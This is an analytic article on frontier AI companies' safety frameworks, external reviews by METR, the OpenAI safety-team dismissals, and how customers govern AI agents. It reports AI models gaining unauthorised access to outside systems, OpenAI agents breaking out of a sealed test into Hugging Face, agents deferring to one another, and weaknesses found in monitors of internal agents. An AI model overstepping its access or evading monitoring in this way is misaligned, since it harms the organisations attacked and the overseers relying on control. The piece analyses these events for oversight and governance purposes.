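OpenAI considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google considers whether the increase in the likelihood of harm is "acceptable" with safeguards in place. Google adds that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

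In this invented example, a company wants to release a model that could help novices make a known pathogen. With its current safeguards, the release would add a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or five expected deaths a year. The model would also save three lives a year by speeding up medical research. A stricter filter would cut the expected deaths to two a year, but it would block so much research that the model would save only one life a year. A rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

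| Company standard | Question | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has the company reduced the risk enough? | Release the model with the stricter filter, which removes more than half of the risk |
| Google | Is the added likelihood of harm acceptable? | Release it now, because attackers can already use the rival's model |
| Anthropic | Do the benefits justify the risk? | Don't release it with either filter, unless the board and the Trust accept an argument based on the rival's model |

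Each company could also reach a different answer under its own standard. OpenAI's advisers could call the existing filter sufficient, especially since they consider the risk from other companies' models. Google could decide that five expected deaths are too many whatever its rivals do. Anthropic could count broader benefits, such as what the model would contribute to safety research. None of the three standards includes numbers, so an outsider would struggle to show that a particular decision broke one.

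OpenAI's wording pushes the company to use a better safeguard when one is available. But the best available safeguards might still leave a large risk, and the decision would then depend on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Anthropic's standard makes the trade-off explicit, but the company estimates both the risks and the benefits, and it earns money if it finds that the benefits are greater. Anthropic does promise to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from rival models. That promise is useful because critics dispute whether a company should be able to cite its rivals' models at all.

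### Checks by employees and auditors

A Risk Report must also look back at changes in safeguards and at goals that Anthropic missed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in that report. It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. This suggests that the previous rating, which the company's leaders had approved, was too favourable. The duty to look back exposed the error, but only after the gap had lasted eleven months.

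At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report unredacted. Until July 2026, everyone at the company with regular clearance received this full version, but most of them now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. With 200 readers of the full report, it would still be hard to hide that a public version was misleading. The check would be stronger if the policy required some of those readers to come from outside the teams whose work the report assesses.

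About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer should notice a late report or a missing approval, but does not assess whether the company was right to call a risk low.

Anthropic's employees can anonymously report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. A board member can receive complaints about the officer. The company promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

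Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can raise a concern through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate and correct violations. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, though OpenAI may limit access to very sensitive information. This is valuable because employees can't object to a decision without knowing what the advisers recommended. Google's governance section mentions escalation procedures but does not describe a reporting channel for employees.

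### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic says it wants outside reviews of its Risk Reports to become normal practice, but its policy requires them in only two situations. One is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, which it has had the power to do since April. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and argued that it should at least do so next time.

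The first rule could soon apply, because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, and its next report is due by mid-February 2027. However, the rule applies only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and the announcement was about the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The policy's summary table lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, with no exception for lightly redacted reports. But according to a footnote, the table adds nothing to the commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule probably applies. Anthropic could remove the doubt by having the next report reviewed anyway.

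In a compulsory review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. A critical review can embarrass the company or improve its next report, but it comes too late to delay the original decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

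The voluntary reviews of the August report took longer. METR published one after 67 days and another after 83. By then, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### What METR concluded

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the March 2026 review, which covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used non-public evidence from Anthropic and its own measurements of the model, which made it less dependent on the company's account.

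In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also assessed the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version, and found that even with them the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

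Anthropic's leaders had therefore relied on a poor argument to approve a conclusion that METR considered correct. This did little harm with Opus 4.6, but they could approve a dangerous model on the basis of an equally poor argument. In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, although it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research.

METR has also run a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It considered what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. According to METR, the companies let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work.

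The pilot's assessment period ended on March 16, so it could not have covered the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI trained in May and June. Even a thorough review goes out of date within months if the company keeps training new models.

Two narrower exercises found specific faults. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one of its employees had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

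Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set its search had missed that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

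### How independent are the reviewers?

Anthropic chooses who reviews its reports. For a compulsory review, the Trust must approve the choice, and the reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. These rules address the obvious conflicts of interest, but reviewers also depend on the company for access, so a reviewer who expects to need access again next year has a reason to soften any criticism.

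METR's terms have varied a good deal from one project to another.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | What the companies could control |
|---|---|---|
| October review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter | The internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| November review of Anthropic's automated research chapter | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
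| Pilot with four developers | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions and that the company made no redactions. A right of veto still weakens a review, because readers would probably never hear about a review that the company had blocked.

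The terms in November were better, but Anthropic's heavy redactions still limited what METR could publish. METR explained that it could not even describe some of them clearly without revealing secrets. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see roughly where the gaps are.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what reviewers see and publish. An outside organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

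There is also some evidence that a critical reviewer can keep its access. Anthropic gave METR much more information later in the year than it had before METR's critical review in May. But one company's cooperation is weak evidence of how others would act, and few organisations have the skills to do these reviews. If an independent body assigned reviewers and set minimum terms of access, a company could no longer avoid a harsh reviewer by choosing a different one.

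### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also need employees who can explain what they are looking at. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues who worked on safety, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals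 to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not published the specific findings.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason the company gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to make sure AI models can still be monitored. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

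Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a joint letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. They say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. They also deny leaking information about Astra to the press.

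Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The two accounts could be partly compatible, since someone can do valuable safety work and still break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI also has to be able to enforce such rules, or it could not safely give reviewers access to its secrets.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. If they don't know what Korbak did wrong, their safest course is to tell reviewers as little as possible. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without revealing anything about the three cases, and doing so would also help it enforce its rules.

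The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. In September, chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. METR published its findings on OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the letter, so the relationship had not broken down completely, although METR may have done much of that work before the dismissals.

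## Rules for companies that buy or build on frontier models

A company that uses a frontier model through the supplier's service doesn't hold the weights and had no part in the decision to release the model. It has a contract, a system card and whatever it learns from using the model. Its rules therefore focus on what it can control, mainly the tasks it gives the model and the data and systems the model can reach.

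### Sorting by use

Customer policies usually rate each use of a model separately, based on the sensitivity of the data and the consequences of an error. For example, a hospital might use the same model to summarise staff meetings and to suggest drug doses. A mistake in a meeting summary would be embarrassing, but a mistake in a dose could kill someone. If the hospital applied the same controls to both uses, they would be too strict for the summaries or too weak for the doses.

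In a November framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests rating a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and how closely people oversee it, rather than by "technical sophistication" (OCC, 2026). In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

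The White House budget office applied the same principle in April 2025, when it told federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Joint Commission, an American accreditation body, published guidance for hospitals with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Its main headings include privacy, bias, monitoring and staff training, and none is specific to frontier models.

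Few large companies that only buy AI publish their internal rules in full. Microsoft, which both builds and uses models, has a frontier policy that covers dangerous capabilities and a separate review for "sensitive uses", such as those that could affect someone's legal position or cause injury.

### Few regulators single out frontier models

American bank regulators have written little that applies to frontier models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from relying on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults, but not Claude or GPT-6 Astra. KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to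 request information on generative and agentic AI.

The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap, but it places no new requirements on banks. Its vocabulary can also mislead, because the OCC follows a recent executive order in calling all AI "Super Intelligence", even the simple agent in its example. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

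The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, has gone further than the American agencies. Its guidelines of October 7 cover every financial institution and every AI technology, and take effect a year later (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Firms remain accountable for AI that a third party develops or operates (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

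The 2025 draft of those guidelines rated uses by impact, complexity and reliance, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Complexity is the closest of these to capability, but a complex model isn't necessarily a capable one. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

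British authorities mention frontier models by name, but as a threat to banks. In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, which regulates financial firms, the Bank of England and the Treasury judged that frontier models already exceed a skilled practitioner's cyber abilities. They told firms to prepare to fix more security flaws, and to fix them faster. The statement sets no new expectations and doesn't discuss how a bank should approve a frontier model for its own staff.

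The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the most detailed official advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The advice applies to agents of any capability and mentions frontier models only in its reading list. The American standards agency NIST likewise built its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework around the context in which an organisation uses a system. It launched a separate initiative on standards for agents in February 2026.

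### When capability should matter

A company that rates a model by its use assumes the model will stay within that use. The Hugging Face break-in began with a test that was supposed to be sealed off. A much weaker model with the same task and permissions would probably have just failed the test.

Capability matters more when an agent works for hours, because it takes many actions before anyone checks them. For illustration, suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage. The chance that at least one causes damage is about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). A less capable model might get stuck after ten actions and so have fewer chances to cause damage.

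A model that finds software flaws can also weaken the customer's other controls. For example, a bank might restrict an agent to one folder through access settings that nobody has checked for years. If those settings contain a mistake, a weak model may never discover it, but a strong one might find it while looking for another way to finish its task. Broad credentials are dangerous with any model, and a more capable model can do more with them.

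Customers can't run most dangerous-capability tests themselves, but they can use the supplier's results. A software firm could require a sealed environment and a security review for any agent built on a model that OpenAI rates High or Critical in cybersecurity, even if the task looks routine. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the firm would have to decide for itself when Claude agents need these controls, perhaps based on the tests in the system card.

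The six cyber agencies are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The OCC, by contrast, lists payments and credit decisions among the uses its examiners may encounter. The agencies' advice is a sensible default for a company new to agents. Many companies already use agents for riskier work, though, and they need the agencies' more specific advice on permissions, approvals and monitoring.

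### Approved models and supplier changes

An approved-model list records which models staff may use and for what. A useful entry gives the exact version, the service that runs it, the access tier, the permitted uses and data, and the person responsible. The tier matters because the same model can be offered with different safeguards, as with Fable and Mythos. A company that approved Fable 5 at launch also approved, perhaps unknowingly, its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8.

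Agents need a similar list for their tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend allowing only approved tools and versions, partly because attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. They also recommend keeping a registry of agents and denying access to any agent not in it.

A supplier can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and a customer's earlier approval can then be out of date. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a new classifier, a customer's security team could have found that the model now blocked work it had done in June. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that, under the framework, a bank may reassess each use when material changes occur. The bank has to know about a change to do that, so its contract should require notice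 and, if possible, let it stay on a fixed version while it tests the new one.

A full review of every change would take too long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after the first Astra, so a company that took three months to approve the first would have finished after the second came out. A faster method is to run a fixed set of test cases on the old and new versions, and hold a full review only if the results differ materially, or if the supplier reports a new dangerous capability or changes the safeguards.

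The Federal Reserve guidance doesn't cover these models, but its advice for urgent cases is still useful. A bank that has to use a model before finishing validation should consider limiting how it uses the model or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new purpose, so approval for summarising contracts shouldn't automatically cover negotiating them.

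### What a system card can tell a customer

A system card can give customers information they couldn't get alone, such as whether the model reached a danger threshold, how it behaved in tests of deception, and where the developer doubts its own results. A hospital, for example, has no reason to repeat OpenAI's virology tests.

The card can't show how well the model will do the customer's work with the customer's data and tools. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident showed how much a model's behaviour can depend on the instructions and software around it. A customer that writes its own agent software is using a set-up that the developer never tested. The card also describes the model at one date, and the supplier may later change the model or correct the card.

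The customer therefore needs its own tests, even when the supplier keeps the training data and methods secret. Suppose a bank tries a model on 300 past complaints, chosen to represent its usual work, and finds no serious errors. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, using the common approximation for a 95% upper limit:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If the model then handles 10,000 complaints a month, it could make up to 100 serious errors a month. The bank might accept that if staff read every draft reply, but not if the model closes accounts automatically.

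The cyber agencies recommend testing agents with different tools and at different levels of autonomy, since web search or the ability to run code can change the risk. They also warn that an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. A customer can rely less on tests by giving an agent few permissions at first and adding more as it works reliably on real tasks.

### Permissions and human approval

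Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent that installs security patches broad write access to its files. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. If it had been permitted to install patches but not to alter logs, it could only have installed the patch.

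The agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, with credentials that expire when the job is done. The company's systems should check permissions at every request, because an agent that passed a check at start-up may later be working on something different. Agents should not be able to widen their own permissions.

Human approval makes the most difference for actions that nobody can undo. If only five of the 200 actions in the earlier example are irreversible, a person can check those five carefully, and the company can repair mistakes in the other 195. A person who had to approve all 200 would probably start approving them without reading. The agencies recommend human approval for actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

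The OCC distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a person approves an action before it happens, from "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which a person watches and can intervene. The second suits fast work if the person has enough time to react, so it offers little protection against a payment that goes through in a second.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This provides less protection than it appears to if the agents are copies of one model, since they may all miss the same problem or defer to one another, as some of the agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

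### Logs and the off switch

After an accident, a company has to find out which agent acted, on whose request and with what information. The agencies recommend logging prompts, tool use, messages between agents and changes in permissions, and keeping the logs where agents can't alter them. They acknowledge that the logs can be enormous and repetitive. The logs may also contain patients' or customers' private data, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

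The supplier may keep records too. Anthropic, for example, stores traffic on its strongest models for 30 days as a safeguard against misuse. A hospital whose rules forbid suppliers from storing patient data would have to negotiate an exception, remove the data first or choose another model.

When a company switches off an agent, the agent may already have started other agents, scheduled later jobs or left a half-finished change in a database. Staff therefore need to stop all of its processes, revoke its credentials and restore a known good version of whatever it changed. Before it needs to shut an agent down, a company should practise these steps and decide who can order them without waiting for a manager.

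The supplier can also switch off the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, or the model's safeguards may stop a task by mistake. The OCC framework therefore covers keeping critical business processes running when an AI system fails. A second supplier's model is a useful backup only if the company has already approved and tested it. For some tasks, staff who still know how to do the work are a better backup.

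### When a customer takes on a developer's duties

A customer that retrains a model can become responsible for it as a developer. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

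Very few customers will reach that limit. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example, a third of the original training is 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If a bank fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents, it uses

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

That is one ten-thousandth of the limit. The bank would have to train on 10 trillion tokens to reach it.

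If the customer can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A customer that crosses the limit must document its modification, including the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the customer also takes on the heavier duties to assess and reduce that risk.

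The one-third rule spares ordinary customers a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. A company could train an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, as researchers did with Llama 2, and stay far below the limit. It could also connect an unmodified model to a payment system without using any training compute.

The AI Act has a separate test for "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Once those provisions apply, a bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, even without retraining the model. This test depends on what the bank does with the model, so it is closer to how customers rate their own uses.

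Customers have to do some of a developer's work themselves, regardless of what the law requires. For example, a hospital that downloads an open model has to secure its own copy and decide whether to run classifiers. No supplier will monitor its traffic or fix a jailbreak overnight. The hospital gains control over its data, but it needs staff who can do this work.

### Illustration: one model, two uses

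A hypothetical retailer uses the same frontier model to draft marketing text and to fix production code, the software that runs its live website.

| | Drafting marketing text | Repairing production code |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | Published product information | Source code and error logs, with customer details removed |
| What it can change | Nothing; staff copy the text themselves | A separate copy of the code |
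| Credentials | None | Temporary access to one code repository, none to the live site |
| Who approves the use | The head of marketing | The engineering lead and the security team |
| Tests beforehand | A few dozen sample drafts | Past bugs in a sealed environment, including files with hidden malicious instructions |
| Human approval | An editor reads each piece before publication | One engineer reviews each repair and another approves its release |
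| Logs | Ordinary account records | Every prompt, command and tool call |
| Switching off | Staff write the text | Stop the agent, revoke its access and restore the previous version |
| When the supplier changes the model | A quick check of sample drafts | A full rerun of the tests before switching |

Suppose the website's payment page fails at two in the morning. The agent reads the error logs, reproduces the fault in its sealed environment and writes a fix, but two engineers must check the fix before the agent can release it. The retailer will be tempted to let the agent release fixes at night without this check.

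That could be reasonable for a small change to how the page displays prices, if the site can automatically return to the previous version. It would be a mistake for a change to the customer database, because restoring the old code would not bring back deleted records. If the model can also find unknown software flaws, the security team should check that its test environment cannot connect to the internet or the live site, even though the agent's task is only to fix a payment page.

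The marketing use needs few controls only while the model can't take actions. If the marketing team connected it to the customer list and let it send emails, the retailer would have to rate the use again, because the same model could then send the wrong price to a million people. The retailer couldn't recall those emails once customers had read them.

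## Whether the commitments hold under competition and law

All of these customers depend on the developer to keep its safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of the best known, a promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models became dangerous enough to need them.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used to call its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI read this as an implied promise to pause. Version 3 of the policy dropped that wording, though Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. Anthropic now lists safeguards that it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do, and more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone.

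The old promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

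Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, points out in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He grants that people could easily think the company was binding itself "to the mast". GovAI criticizes Anthropic for never correcting that impression.

Both the old policy and the new one therefore depend on competitors. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors' safeguards lagged. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in certain situations. The difference matters most when nobody knows how careful competitors are. Anthropic used to need evidence that a competitor was careless before it could do less, whereas it now needs evidence that competitors are careful, or far behind, before it has to do more.

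Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three such situations. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
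| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Safeguards that reduce overall risk at least as much as theirs | Yes, until it catches up |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. Competitors can also release Anthropic by saying nothing, because it may then lack the evidence that either of the first two rows requires.

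Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the research threshold, partly because of models it expected to build. That might satisfy the first condition in the first row. The second would still require clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and every other developer were well behind.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and the current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so. GovAI noted that version 3 left unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't maintain even the safeguards it had promised unconditionally.

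### The argument for the change

Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. A promise to stop regardless of what others do could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company repeated the warning in June, even as it called for a way to slow down if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage.

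The claim about total risk is clearly right for misuse, since an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. It is less convincing for accidents. No other company's models were involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so more care at Google or Anthropic would not have prevented the break-in. A company that pauses removes its own share of the accident risk even if no other company pauses.

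Whether a company that pauses alone loses the lead to someone worse depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI held up its largest training run in August and still released Astra on September 3. A year-long pause would be more likely to lose the lead. A delay of any given length also forgoes more progress as development speeds up. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, a six-week halt would forgo as much progress as an 11-week halt used to.

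The argument also assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it. That may be true of Anthropic, but any developer can believe the same about itself, and they can't all be more careful than their competitors.

Another claim is that a company that falls behind loses its influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one company put pressure on the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. But he adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still exert this pressure to some extent, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

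Those two concessions considerably weaken the case against one company pausing alone. If a company in second place can still influence the others, it can delay briefly without losing all its influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws the harsher conclusion that Anthropic's strategy pushes competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade-off if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

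If the whole argument is sound, it shows that a promise to pause should have an exception for careless competitors, but Anthropic's old promise already had one. Anthropic went further for more practical reasons. It found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Unclear results made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic considered defining these safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

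### Whether a promise that yields to competition still constrains

A promise to pause is useful only when a company would rather continue, and competition is the main reason it would. If the promise lapses whenever competition is strong, it seems to bind the company only when the company has little reason to break it. GovAI argues that under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. It says a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not cause the same reaction.

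GovAI nevertheless came to prefer the new policy, after a negative first reaction. It thought Anthropic had three options:

- Keep the promise and really pause, at the cost of falling behind.
- Keep the promise and use the exception, which would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk its own models added.
- Drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

GovAI thought the third was the most honest. It also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so it saw the change as a smaller loss than other critics did.

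Anthropic arguably had a fourth option, which was to keep the old starting point and let an outside body decide whether competitors were careless enough to justify an exception. That would have addressed the worry about falling behind without leaving the decision to the company that benefits from the exception. Anthropic says it knows of no well-established organisations that review risk reports, and judging competitors would be harder still. But GovAI argues that Anthropic could help to create such organisations by promising to work with them. It also suggests less demanding promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for safety goals.

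The best argument for the new policy is that it makes honesty about thresholds easier. Crossing a threshold used to mean expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Under the 2025 policy, a declaration like the one in November would have required much stronger security, and nobody can know whether Anthropic would have made it.

GovAI worried that other companies could copy the weaker promises without the reports that came with them, because many had modelled their policies on Anthropic's. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades AI companies' risk management, had already called the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy a step backwards because it replaced specific commitments with more general ones. Anthropic usually replies that specific rules go out of date. That is a good reason to change a test, but a weaker reason to drop the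 consequence of failing it.

### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

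Google can take similar available models into account when it judges the remaining risk, and its security only has to match its competitors'. OpenAI has to keep stronger protections than the competitor it cites. In its February 2025 framework, Google went further, saying that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic must explain its decision in more detail than either. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report. It must also explain there how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

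OpenAI's clause has the strictest written conditions of the three, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic relies on disclosure and on its board. Google relies on its general judgement about acceptable risk, so an outsider might never learn how much a competitor's model had affected a decision.

### How risk can ratchet upwards

Arguments about marginal risk are sometimes correct. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a strict filter on a paid service will stop very few determined attackers but will still get in the way of legitimate users.

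The argument causes problems when several companies use it about one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies offer equally capable models and every attacker tries all three. Each company's safeguards stop some share of attackers, independently of the other two.

| | Company A stops | Company B stops | Company C stops | Attackers who get help somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
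| At the start | 95% | 90% | 80% | 32% |
| A relaxes | 85% | 90% | 80% | 39% |
| B relaxes | 85% | 82% | 80% | 44% |
| C relaxes | 85% | 82% | 70% | 51% |

The last column is 1 minus the product of the three shares. At the start, for instance, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.32.

The share of attackers who get help has risen from about a third to a half, though each company can say that many of them would have found help anyway and that its own change added only five to seven percentage points. A and B remain more protective than C, as OpenAI's clause would require of them, but C's last step gives them room to relax their safeguards again.

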